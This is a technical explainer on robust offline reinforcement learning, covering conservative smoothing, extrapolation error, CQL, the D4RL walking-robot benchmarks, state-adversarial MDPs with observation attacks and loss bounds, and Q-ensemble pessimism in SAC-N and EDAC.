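# Conservative smoothing and adversarial state perturbations in offline reinforcement learning

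## Offline reinforcement learning and errors in what an agent observes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, with no further interaction with the environment. This is appealing mostly because letting a half-trained agent experiment on a real robot, car or patient is slow and can be dangerous, and logs of past behaviour often exist already.

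Once deployed, an agent trained offline has to act on sensor readings, which are sometimes wrong because of noise or tampering by an attacker. *RORL* (Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning; Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training technique for this problem called conservative smoothing. The technique trains the agent to respond in nearly the same way when a reading shifts a little, while keeping its estimates of future reward low near the edge of the recorded data.

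### A walking robot

One example is Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot in a two-dimensional world. It has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, connected by six hinges. At each step the agent receives 17 numbers, according to the *Walker2D* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard simulators. Eight are positions and angles, such as the height of the torso and the bend of each joint, and nine are velocities. These numbers describe the *state*, written *s*. The *action*, *a*, is a set of six torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1.

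The walker receives a *reward*, *r*, after each action. The reward is 1 point if the walker is still upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian. Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds, or eight simulated seconds.

A *policy*, π, is the rule that turns a state into an action, or more exactly into a probability distribution over actions. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count: a reward *t* steps away gets multiplied by γ to the power *t*. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is worth about 37% of the same reward now. The *Q-function* puts these together. It estimates the future reward of taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy:

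$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

For the walker, this is the value of applying these six torques now and following the policy from the next step on.

In an undisturbed simulation, the readings and the state are effectively the same, and papers write *s* for both. The difference matters when a reading is wrong.

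### Why untried actions look too good

An agent learns its Q-function by making it agree with itself from one step to the next. Given a recorded transition (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*), where *s′* is the state that followed, training moves Q(*s*, *a*) towards the target

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

The state *s′* comes from the dataset, but the action *a′* comes from the policy being trained, and the data may contain nothing like it at that state. Such an action is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). The Q-function, a neural network, still outputs a value for it by extrapolating from the data, and that value can be wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this mistake extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

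Q-value estimates for actions missing from the dataset can be too high or too low. The policy looks for the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to choose overestimated ones, and their inflated values then enter the training targets for earlier steps. An agent learning online can correct these errors by trying the actions. If it applies an overvalued torque and falls over, it lowers the estimate. Offline training doesn't allow this correction because the agent can't try new actions.

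Fujimoto and colleagues showed how severe this problem can be in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents at the same time, with the same algorithm and on the same million transitions, but only one agent collected the data. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. In a second experiment, they gave the agent recordings of a trained expert. Copying the expert would have been enough, but the agent overrated actions the expert never took, drifted towards them, and failed to learn the task.

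The usual cure is *pessimism*: deliberately lowering value estimates where the data give little support. (Many papers say "conservatism" for the same thing.) One standard form is conservative Q-learning, or CQL, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. CQL adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes Q-values down for the actions a value-seeking policy would pick and up for the actions in the data:

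$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

Here *D* is the dataset, μ approximates the policy that would maximise the current Q-function, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is large enough and the data satisfy some assumptions, the estimated value of the policy at recorded states is below its true value with high probability.

The ordinary training target still holds the values of the recorded actions in place, so the penalty does not simply lower every Q-value. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes these actions as anchored. Another family of methods, which includes RORL, bases its pessimism on the disagreement among several Q-functions.

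### The D4RL walking tasks

Most of the evidence on conservative smoothing comes from one benchmark, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which provides datasets and matching simulators so that researchers can train a policy on recorded data and then test it by running it. The three relevant robots are Walker2d, Hopper and Halfcheetah. Hopper has a single leg, and the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page lists 11 readings and three torques. Halfcheetah is a two-legged runner whose reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large torques, and its episodes never end early, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page. If faulty readings make Halfcheetah stumble, it therefore only loses some speed, whereas a stumble can end Walker2d's episode and lose it all the remaining reward.

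| Robot | Readings | Torques | Return of a random policy | Return of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah | 17 | 6 | −280.18 | 12,135.0 |
| hopper | 11 | 3 | −20.27 | 3,234.3 |
| walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1.63 | 4,592.3 |

The returns in the table are total undiscounted rewards per episode. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them as reference values for the benchmark.

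Each robot comes with five types of dataset. The *random* data come from an untrained policy with random settings. For *medium*, the benchmark's makers trained a policy online with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, stopped training early, and recorded a million steps of the policy's behavior. *Medium-replay* contains everything that policy experienced in training up to the medium level, so it mixes poor early attempts with better later ones. *Expert* data come from a fully trained policy, and *medium-expert* mixes equal parts of expert data and weaker data. In the first release, a medium-expert set had two million transitions, while the medium-replay sets for halfcheetah and walker2d had only about 100,000.

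Raw returns mean little across robots, so researchers report a *normalised score*:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}$$

A random policy scores 0 and one that matches the expert scores 100. Fu and colleagues ran an early offline method called BEAR on walker2d-medium and got an average return of 2,717.0. Subtracting the random policy's return leaves 2,715.37, which is 59.1% of the 4,590.67 gap between the random and expert returns, so BEAR's score is 59.1. Scores can exceed 100 because the "expert" is just one trained agent. In the same study, CQL scored 111.0 on walker2d-medium-expert.

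Different behaviours can produce the same score. A walker could score 59 by moving slowly but safely for the full eight seconds, or by running well and falling halfway through. Comparing scores between papers is also risky, much riskier than comparing scores from a single table. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, scores 6.6 on walker2d-medium in the original D4RL results and 70.9 in the RORL paper, which used a later release of the data.

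Fu and colleagues included these tasks for continuity with earlier work, but warned that benchmarks built on recordings of trained agents can give a misleading sense of progress because real logs are messier. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still uses all three robots.

### Four problems that share the name "robustness"

A paper on "robust" offline reinforcement learning may be about any of several quite different failures.

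In the first case, the true state is ordinary but the agent observes it incorrectly. For example, the walker's torso is upright, as it was thousands of times in the data, but the sensor reports a lean of a few hundredths of a radian. The walker's next state depends on its true state and the torques the agent applies, so the error can do harm only by changing those torques. An error chosen to hurt the agent, within some limit on its size, is an *observation attack*. Conservative smoothing addresses this problem.

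In the second case, the readings are accurate, but the robot is in an unfamiliar state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem as the policy reaching, at test time, states that have zero density in the dataset. The paper attributes this to the policy's own untested actions, chance in the environment, and outside disturbances such as wind or a person getting in the way. Typical offline methods never train the policy in such states, so it behaves erratically there and may move further from the data with every step. The paper's method adds random noise to recorded states during training and teaches the policy to pick actions that lead from the noisy state back to good, familiar ones.

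Training on errors in the observation resembles smoothing, which also begins by moving a recorded state *s* to a neighbour *ŝ*, but the two teach the agent different things at *ŝ*. Suppose a robot's torso appears to lean at *ŝ*. If it really is leaning, the robot should apply torques that correct the lean, but if only the sensor is wrong, it should apply the torques for standing upright, because correcting a lean that does not exist will create one. An agent that receives only *ŝ* cannot tell which case it is in. The right torques for the two cases are nearly the same when the perturbation is very small, and differ more as it grows.

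The third problem is changed physics. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, separates disturbances of the environment from disturbances of the agent's observations and from disturbances of its actions, which could count as a fifth problem. In Walker2d, for example, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9 up to version 4 of the simulator, and version 5 set both to 1.9. A policy trained on the old recordings and run in the new simulator would get accurate readings, but its right foot would grip the ground more than it did in the recordings.

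The fourth is corrupted training data, which does its damage before the agent acts. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to 30% of the transitions in D4RL datasets, at a scale of one standard deviation. The noise sharply reduced the performance of EDAC, a pessimistic ensemble method that does very well on clean data, which An, Moon and colleagues introduced in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021). Behaviour cloning lost 0.4% on average. A deliberate attacker can do harm by altering much less data. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 1% of a dataset, targeting rare sequences of behaviour, and cut the trained agent's performance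 by as much as 90%.

Success at the first problem does not imply success at the other three. A policy that hardly changes its torques when the readings shift will also be slow to change them when the walker has actually begun to tip. Smoothness over readings does not help the agent detect that the floor has become stickier. And training a policy to be steady around its recorded states is of little use if the records are false. Robustness to one problem may carry over to another. The RORL paper cites work on online agents in which training against disturbed actions also helped when the physics changed. But that result concerns a different pair of problems, and a similar benefit from training against wrong readings would have to be tested separately.

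### Careful about actions, abrupt across states

A pessimistic agent avoids actions it has little data on, but this does not ensure that it copes well with slightly wrong readings. CQL's penalty compares different actions at the same recorded state and has no term that compares the same action across neighbouring states.

Kumar and colleagues point out that training never evaluates the Q-function at a state outside the dataset, because the *s′* in every target is a recorded state. This removes one source of error during training, but it also means that training does not directly constrain the Q-function's values at unrecorded states. A slightly wrong reading nearly always gives an unrecorded state, because a state made up of 17 continuous numbers is very unlikely to match one in the data exactly.

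Even a small change in the estimated values can matter, because the policy depends on which action has the highest value. Suppose a firm push with the left thigh is worth 400 and a gentle one 399 at the true state, but 399 and 400 at the misread state. Each estimate has changed by only about a quarter of a percent, yet the preferred torque has switched from firm to gentle. A real policy network would make the switch somewhat more gradual, but it could still be steep.

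Yang and colleagues motivated RORL by demonstrating this on CQL. They trained CQL on walker2d-medium, then shifted each reading in recorded states by up to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.14, measured on a scale that gives all readings a comparable spread. They chose the shifts that most changed the policy's behaviour. The Q-values of the same actions changed more as the allowed shift grew. When the walker had to act on shifted readings, its performance dropped significantly even for very small shifts.

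The RORL paper goes further and suggests that conservatism itself can impair robustness. This demonstration can't settle that, because it covers one method on one dataset and includes no agent trained without pessimism. It shows only that CQL can learn to distrust untried actions at the states in its data and still choose very different torques when a reading moves by a small fraction of its normal range.

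## How an attacker perturbs observations and what the theory says about the damage

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a reward function R, a discount factor γ, and probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. An MDP doesn't cover observation attacks, in which the state the agent reads can differ from the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends the MDP to allow this difference and calls the result a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, or SA-MDP.

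The setting adds an attacker, a function ν that turns each true state *s* into a reported state ν(s). At each step, the agent draws an action from π(· | ν(s)), but the environment still uses the true *s* to determine the reward and next state. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose GPS position is slightly off. The car plans a route that would be safe from the reported position and drives into a wall.

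An attacker who could report anything would make the problem trivial, so each state has a set B(s) of permitted reports. For the walking robots this set is a box:

$$B_\epsilon(s)=\left\{\hat{s} : \max_i |\hat{s}_i-s_i|\le\epsilon\right\}$$

The perturbation radius ε limits how much each reading can change, after normalisation has put all readings on a common scale, but not how many readings can change at once. In Walker2d, all 17 can be off by the full ε, each upwards or downwards, so the allowed perturbations form a box with 2¹⁷ = 131,072 corners. Most work in this area uses the same box, including recent papers such as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025).

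### Neither hidden information nor changed physics

Two related older models don't cover this case. One is the *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the standard model of imperfect sensors. In a POMDP, the agent receives an observation drawn from fixed probabilities that depend on the true state. This describes a worn sensor with random noise well, but not an attacker, who chooses ν after studying the policy and so changes the distribution of readings. If the agent learns to compensate for one kind of error, the attacker can switch to another.

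In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that when an attacker's strategy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary POMDP. The best policy in a POMDP typically uses memory, because past observations can reveal information that a single false observation hides.

The other candidate, the *robust* MDP, models changes in the environment's dynamics. The agent observes the true state, but the transition probabilities take their worst values within some set. In an SA-MDP, the attacker can only cause actions that the policy would take somewhere in B(s), so a policy with the same action distribution throughout B(s) is immune to observation attacks at *s*.

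### Finding the worst attacker for a fixed policy

Once the policy is fixed, finding the attacker who hurts it most is a standard problem. From the attacker's side the agent is just part of the environment. The attacker's "action" is the report, and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues used this to show that a worst attacker always exists, under the usual conditions for an MDP, and need not randomise or remember anything. The policy's value under that attacker, Ṽ, satisfies

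$$\tilde{V}(s)=\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat{s})\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

The false reading ŝ enters only through the policy. The true *s* governs both the reward and the next state.

We can compute Ṽ by starting from any guess, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. This update is a contraction, meaning that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the equation's only solution. With γ at 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the error to at most a hundredth of its initial size.

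Computing the attacker exactly is practical when the states can be listed and the transition probabilities are known. Walker2d, which has 17 continuous readings, meets neither condition, so robot experiments use approximate attackers, some trained by reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied the exact method to a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The agent's policy was stored in a table, without a neural network. When its observations were correct, the agent walked to the target. The worst-case attacker, which could only report one of the four cells neighbouring the agent's true position, made it step into a trap repeatedly. Neural networks are therefore not the only source of the weakness. Even a policy that is optimal under correct observations can fail, because the action stored for a neighbouring cell may be wrong for the cell the agent is actually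 in.

The next step in the same experiment was to hold that attacker fixed and solve the resulting POMDP. The solution, a controller with eight memory states, earned close to the full reward. This result covers only one attacker, which could not adapt to the new controller.

### A world with three states

Zhang and colleagues' best-known example is small enough to work by hand. There are three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, arranged in a circle, and two actions, *stay* and *move on*. In S₁ the agent earns 1 point for moving on and nothing for staying. In S₂ and S₃ it earns 1 point for staying and nothing for moving on. The attacker may report any state as any other, and γ is 0.99. (The paper's appendix prints some of the transitions differently, but its explanation and values fit these rules.)

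Without an attacker, the best policy is to leave S₁ and then stay put. It earns a reward of 1 at every step, so its discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state. If the attacker reports S₁ as S₂, and both S₂ and S₃ as S₁, the agent stays in S₁ because it believes it is in S₂. In S₂ or S₃, it moves because it believes it is in S₁. Neither action earns a reward, so its return is zero from any starting state.

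An agent that ignores its readings and chooses each action by coin flip earns a point half the time, so its value is 50 from every starting state. The attacker can't change this, because the agent behaves the same way whatever the readings are.

| Policy | Undisturbed value from S₁, S₂, S₃ | Value under the worst attacker |
|---|---|---|
| leave S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| coin flip | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
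| always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| always move on | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 |

Six of the eight deterministic policies stay in response to some reports and move on in response to others, so the attacker can always trigger the wrong action and they earn zero. The other two, shown in the last two rows of the table, each do worse than the coin flip from at least one of the three starts. This can't happen in an ordinary MDP, where every randomised policy has a deterministic one at least as good in every state.

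However, the coin flip wins only when the policies are compared state by state. If the agent starts in each state a third of the time, "always stay" averages 66.7, which beats the coin flip's 50.

### No policy is best from every start

The same world shows that an SA-MDP may have no optimal policy, if "optimal" means at least as good as every other policy in every state. Such a policy would have to match "always stay" and earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, so it could never leave those two states. Because the attacker can report any state there, including S₁, the policy would have to stay after every report. It would then also stay in S₁ and earn nothing, while a policy that chose by coin flip would earn 50 from there.

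Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would help. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) proves that it doesn't, using essentially the same example. Suppose an agent is in S₁ and receives accurate reports of S₁ at every step. To earn any reward, it must eventually leave. An attacker can send the same sequence of reports to an agent in S₃. That agent can't tell the two situations apart, so it will leave S₃ at the same point, even though it should have stayed.

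Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that a best policy against the worst attacker does exist if the probability distribution over starting states is fixed, the sets of states and actions are finite, and both sides may use memory. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) gives similar results for teams of agents. There may be no policy that is best in every state, but in the paper's example an optimal policy exists once the start is fixed. The non-existence theorem therefore matters much less for the D4RL robots, since a walker begins each episode standing nearly upright and its score is an average over those starts.

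Memory can still raise or lower what the best policy can earn, because the attacker can use it too. In a four-state game that Kaplowitz and colleagues built for the purpose, the agent's guaranteed value fell from 0.25 to 0 when both sides gained memory. In a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway, it rose from 0.759 to 0.817, compared with 0.857 when there was no attacker.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*. They assume that the set of actions is finite and that no permitted perturbation makes the agent observe a state whose best action differs from the true state's. Under these assumptions, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack, so robustness doesn't reduce performance when there is no attack. The three-state world violates the second assumption because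 S₁ has a different best action from its neighbours.

The theory assumes that no step of size ε changes the best action. Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare in complex environments, because they lie close to states where two actions tie for best or where the optimal Q-function jumps. But taken literally, the assumption is very strong when the states form one connected region. A chain of such steps can then link any two states, so a single action must be best everywhere. A walker with continuous torques fits the assumption even less well, because its best torques normally change a little with every change in its state.

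Their other result carries over better. They constructed a task in which a learned Q-function can be very accurate on average and rank the wrong action highest in only a tiny fraction of states, yet from almost any state the attacker can perturb the observation into one of those bad states. The errors are like thin slivers scattered densely across the state space. In their example, a Q-function whose *largest* error is small can't have this fault. Ordinary training mostly controls average error, so good scores on unperturbed observations are poor evidence of robustness.

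### A bound on the lost value

If the best policy is out of reach, one can at least ask how much a given policy stands to lose. The answer of Zhang and colleagues uses the *total variation distance* between two action distributions, D_TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any one set of actions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no actions in common. For every policy π,

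$$\max_s\left\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde{V}_\pi(s)\right\}\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big)$$

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

V_π is the policy's value without an attack, Ṽ_π is its value under the worst attacker, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The proof treats the attacked agent as an unattacked agent with a different policy, π(· | ν(s)), and applies a known bound on the difference in value between two policies. The "1" in the constant accounts for the immediate reward lost by taking a different action. The much larger second term accounts for later losses, since different actions lead to different states.

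When γ is 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so the constant is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802 times the largest reward.

Discounted returns lie between −100 R_max and +100 R_max, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200 R_max. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01. If rewards are never negative, an agent can lose at most 100 R_max, and the threshold is about 0.005. Even at a distance of 0.001, the bound allows a loss of 19.8 R_max.

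Keeping the distance under 0.01 is demanding. Take a policy that outputs mean torques and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. If a false reading moves the vector of means by a length *m*, the distance is about 0.4 *m*/σ. (Zhang and colleagues print a constant twice as large because they dropped a factor of one half from the definition.) To stay under 0.01, the means can move by at most a fortieth of σ. If the policy has no noise, the distance is 1 as soon as the torques change at all. The bound also uses the maximum distance over all states, so one abrupt switch between a firm push and a gentle one, anywhere in the state space, makes it useless.

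Some of this is slack in the proof, and a simple argument removes it. Write δ for the largest distance, and imagine an attacked and an unattacked agent starting from the same state. One can match up their random draws so that they take the same action with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. Until they first differ they earn the same rewards, and after that they can differ by at most 200 R_max, discounted to that moment. The loss is then at most

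$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

This never exceeds the trivial limit. At a distance of 0.01 it comes to about 100 R_max, half of everything there is to lose.

No general bound can be tighter. In a task where each right action earns a reward of +1 until a single wrong one turns all later rewards into −1, an attacker who can induce a 1% chance of error per step causes exactly this loss. Over 100 steps, a 1% risk per step gives a 63% chance of at least one error. A useful guarantee therefore has to draw on facts about the particular task, such as whether a walker can recover from a stumble.

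The theorem does give a reason to train policies that change little when the reading changes, because a smaller distance lowers the upper bound on the loss. This is the main theoretical argument for policy smoothing. However, the theorem bounds only the gap between undisturbed and attacked value, not either value itself. In the three-state world, "always stay" has a distance of zero and loses nothing to any attacker, but it earns nothing from S₁ even without an attack.

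Guarantees are firmer when actions are discrete, because a program can sometimes prove that no permitted perturbation changes the chosen action. Zhang and colleagues did this for Atari games, limiting the change in each pixel's brightness to 1/255. The proof covered every action in the Pong test games, which also guaranteed the score, but only 47.5% of actions in RoadRunner. They thought that reward could not be guaranteed for most tasks because the dynamics are too complex.

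*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead adds Gaussian noise to the observation before the policy uses it. The noisy versions of a true observation and a false one then overlap, and so do the resulting action distributions, no matter how abruptly the policy's actions change between nearby observations. However, the agent acts on a noisy observation even when nobody is attacking.

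### The attacks used to test offline policies

Nobody can exactly compute the worst attacker for a walking robot, so Yang and colleagues tested RORL with three simpler ones. Each chooses a perturbed state ŝ from the box B_ε(s) at every step.

The *random* attack draws ŝ uniformly from the box. It requires no knowledge of the agent and amounts to bounded sensor noise.

The *action-difference* attack looks for the reading that changes the policy's behaviour most:

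$$\hat{s}=\arg\max_{\hat{s}\in B_\epsilon(s)}D_J\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big),\qquad D_J(P\|Q)=\tfrac12\left[D_{KL}(P\|Q)+D_{KL}(Q\|P)\right]$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and D_J averages it over the two directions. It replaces the total variation distance, which is awkward to compute for most distributions. For Gaussian policies, it measures changes relative to the policy's noise. Moving a mean torque from 0.3 to 0.5 gives a divergence of 2 if σ is 0.1, but 0.125 if σ is 0.4.

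The attack searches for a perturbation that makes the right-hand side of the bound above large. But a large bound doesn't imply a large loss. The attack is computed without information about rewards, so it may select a large but harmless change in torque over a small one that trips the robot.

The *min-Q* attack uses the agent's value estimates to aim for harm directly:

$$\hat{s}=\arg\min_{\hat{s}\in B_\epsilon(s)}Q\big(s,\pi(\hat{s})\big)$$

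When an agent has several Q-functions, Yang and colleagues average them. The two arguments deliberately refer to different states. The policy picks its action from the false reading ŝ, but the action takes effect in the true state *s*, so it should be evaluated there. An earlier version of the attack used the false state for both arguments, so it searched for readings that look bad, which are not necessarily the ones that cause bad actions. Zhang and colleagues found that the corrected form worked better.

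Even with a perfect Q-function, the min-Q attack accounts for only one perturbation at a time. Q^π is the value when the agent observes the true state from the next step onwards, but the attacker will perturb later observations too. In the three-state world, a single wrong action lowers the ordinary optimal policy's value from 100 to 99. The min-Q attacker still causes the wrong action at every step, and these repeated 1-point losses reduce the value to 0. The greedy attack is also the most damaging one in that world, but elsewhere an attacker might do more damage overall by accepting less at first to steer the robot into a more vulnerable state.

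The attack also depends on the quality of the Q-function. If its estimates are poor, or flat where they should not be, the attacker perturbs the observation in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues raised this objection to such attacks and trained a separate Q-function for their own, which they called the robust Sarsa attack.

The action-difference and min-Q attacks both search the box for a good ŝ, and Yang and colleagues do this in two ways. *Zeroth-order* search, which takes less compute, uses the objective's values but not its gradients. It draws 50 random points from the box and keeps the best. Their *mixed-order* search draws 20 random starting points, takes 10 gradient steps of size ε/10 from each, moves any point that has left the box back inside, and keeps the best result. An attack named without a qualifier uses zeroth-order search.

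Besides adding variety, the random starts in the mixed-order search keep the gradient search for the action-difference attack from getting stuck at the true reading. At ŝ = s, the two action distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

The difference between the two searches matters more as the number of readings grows. Suppose, as a rough model, that the harm is a weighted sum of the perturbations to the 17 readings, with weights of equal size. The worst perturbation then pushes every reading by the full ε in its harmful direction. A random perturbation pushes some readings in the harmful direction and others in the opposite direction, so most of the effects cancel. On average, the best of 50 random perturbations does a little under a third of the maximum harm with 17 readings, and about 40% with Hopper's 11. Gradient steps can get much closer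 to the maximum because they push all the readings in their harmful directions together. A policy that holds up against the 50-sample attack at ε = 0.1 may therefore have faced nothing worse than a well-aimed attack at a third of that radius.

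## Pessimism from ensembles: SAC-N, EDAC and PBRL

CQL lowers the value of whatever actions the policy favours, with little regard to how uncertain each value is. It treats an untried torque halfway between two well-recorded ones much like a torque far outside the data. A *Q-ensemble*, which is several Q-functions trained on the same data, can distinguish these cases. The Q-functions' estimates end up close together where the data determine an action's value and spread out where the Q-functions have to extrapolate, so the spread can set the size of the penalty.

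RORL and its main rivals in the benchmark tests, SAC-N and EDAC, all use an ensemble in this way.

### SAC-N takes the lowest of N estimates

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, already trains two Q-functions and uses the lower of their two estimates, which counteracts the policy's tendency to seek out overestimated actions. SAC-N raises the number from two to N. As An and colleagues set it out, each round of training goes like this:

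1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*), and at each *s′* sample an action *a′* from the current policy.
2. Compute N values for (*s′*, *a′*) and keep the smallest. These values come from target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the Q-functions that keep the targets from shifting too fast.
3. Form a single target from that minimum, and move all N Q-functions towards it at (*s*, *a*):

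$$y=r+\gamma\left(\min_{j=1,\dots,N}Q'_j(s',a')-\beta\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right)$$

4. Adjust the policy so that its actions at recorded states have a higher minimum value:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\min_{j=1,\dots,N}Q_j(s,a)-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The β term is a bonus for randomness that SAC-N inherits from SAC. The only other change to ordinary Q-learning is the minimum, which appears in both the target and the policy's objective.

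The N networks start from different random weights. Training pulls them towards the same value at every recorded state-action pair, so they come to agree there, but they keep more of their initial differences at other actions. An and colleagues checked this with ten networks on halfcheetah-medium, comparing recorded actions with uniformly random actions at the same states. The random actions had a wider spread of estimates throughout training. The penalty, which is the gap between the ensemble's mean and its minimum, was also much larger for them.

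### How much pessimism each extra network adds

Suppose the N estimates for an action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation σ. The expected value of the lowest is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_j Q_j(s,a)\right]\approx m(s,a)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma(s,a)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and π is the number 3.14159…, not the policy. For N = 10 the fraction is 9.607/10.215, or 0.9405. A standard normal variable falls below 1.56 with that probability, so taking the minimum of ten estimates is roughly the same as subtracting 1.56 standard deviations from their mean.

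| Number of Q-functions | Standard deviations subtracted |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 3.03 |

The number of networks can change which action the policy prefers. For example, a familiar torque might have an ensemble mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 2, while an unfamiliar one has a mean of 410 and a standard deviation of 10. With two networks, the expected minimums are 398.8 and 404.0, so the policy prefers the unfamiliar torque. With ten, they are 396.9 and 394.4, so it prefers the familiar one. With 500, the unfamiliar torque's expected minimum is more than 14 points lower than the familiar one's.

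The coefficient rises very slowly, though, and going from 10 networks to 500 less than doubles it. The formula is also only a guide to what happens in training, because changing N changes the targets, and therefore the values and their spread.

### Why Hopper needed hundreds of networks

For halfcheetah, An and colleagues used ten networks. For walker2d they used 20, except on the expert data, which took 100. Hopper, the simplest of the three robots, took 500 on the random, medium and expert data and 200 on the rest. (Some of this was for consistency. They kept N similar within each robot, and five or fewer networks were enough on the replay datasets.)

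Their explanation concerns the *action gradient* of each Q-function, the direction in which a small change in the torques would raise its estimate fastest. Scale each gradient to length one and write it as g_j. Assume that all the Q-functions give the recorded action *a* the same value, and consider a nearby action *a* + *k***w**, where **w** is a direction of length one and *k* is a small step. To a first approximation Q_j changes by *k* times the inner product of **w** and g_j, so the variance of the estimates at the new action is

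$$\mathrm{Var}_j\big[Q_j(s,a+k\mathbf{w})\big]\approx k^2\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathrm{Var}(g)\,\mathbf{w}$$

If the gradients nearly coincide, this variance is tiny in at least one direction, and an untried action in that direction gets almost no penalty. The geometry makes matters worse. When vectors of length one cluster together, they differ mostly sideways and hardly at all along the direction they share. But the shared direction is the one in which every Q-function predicts an improvement. The policy moves that way, and the minimum barely restrains it. (Real gradients also differ in length, which restores some of the missing spread.)

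An and colleagues proved a bound on the effect. If every pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, then in some direction the variance is at most

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\cdot\frac{N-1}{N}\,k^2\varepsilon$$

where |A| is the number of torques. Hopper has three. With ε at 0.03, the standard deviation in that direction is at most about 0.1*k*, so even 500 networks subtract only about 0.3*k*. If the gradients pointed evenly in all directions, the standard deviation would be about 0.58*k* whichever way the policy moved, and ten networks would subtract 0.9*k*. Ten well-spread networks can therefore restrain the policy more than 500 aligned ones.

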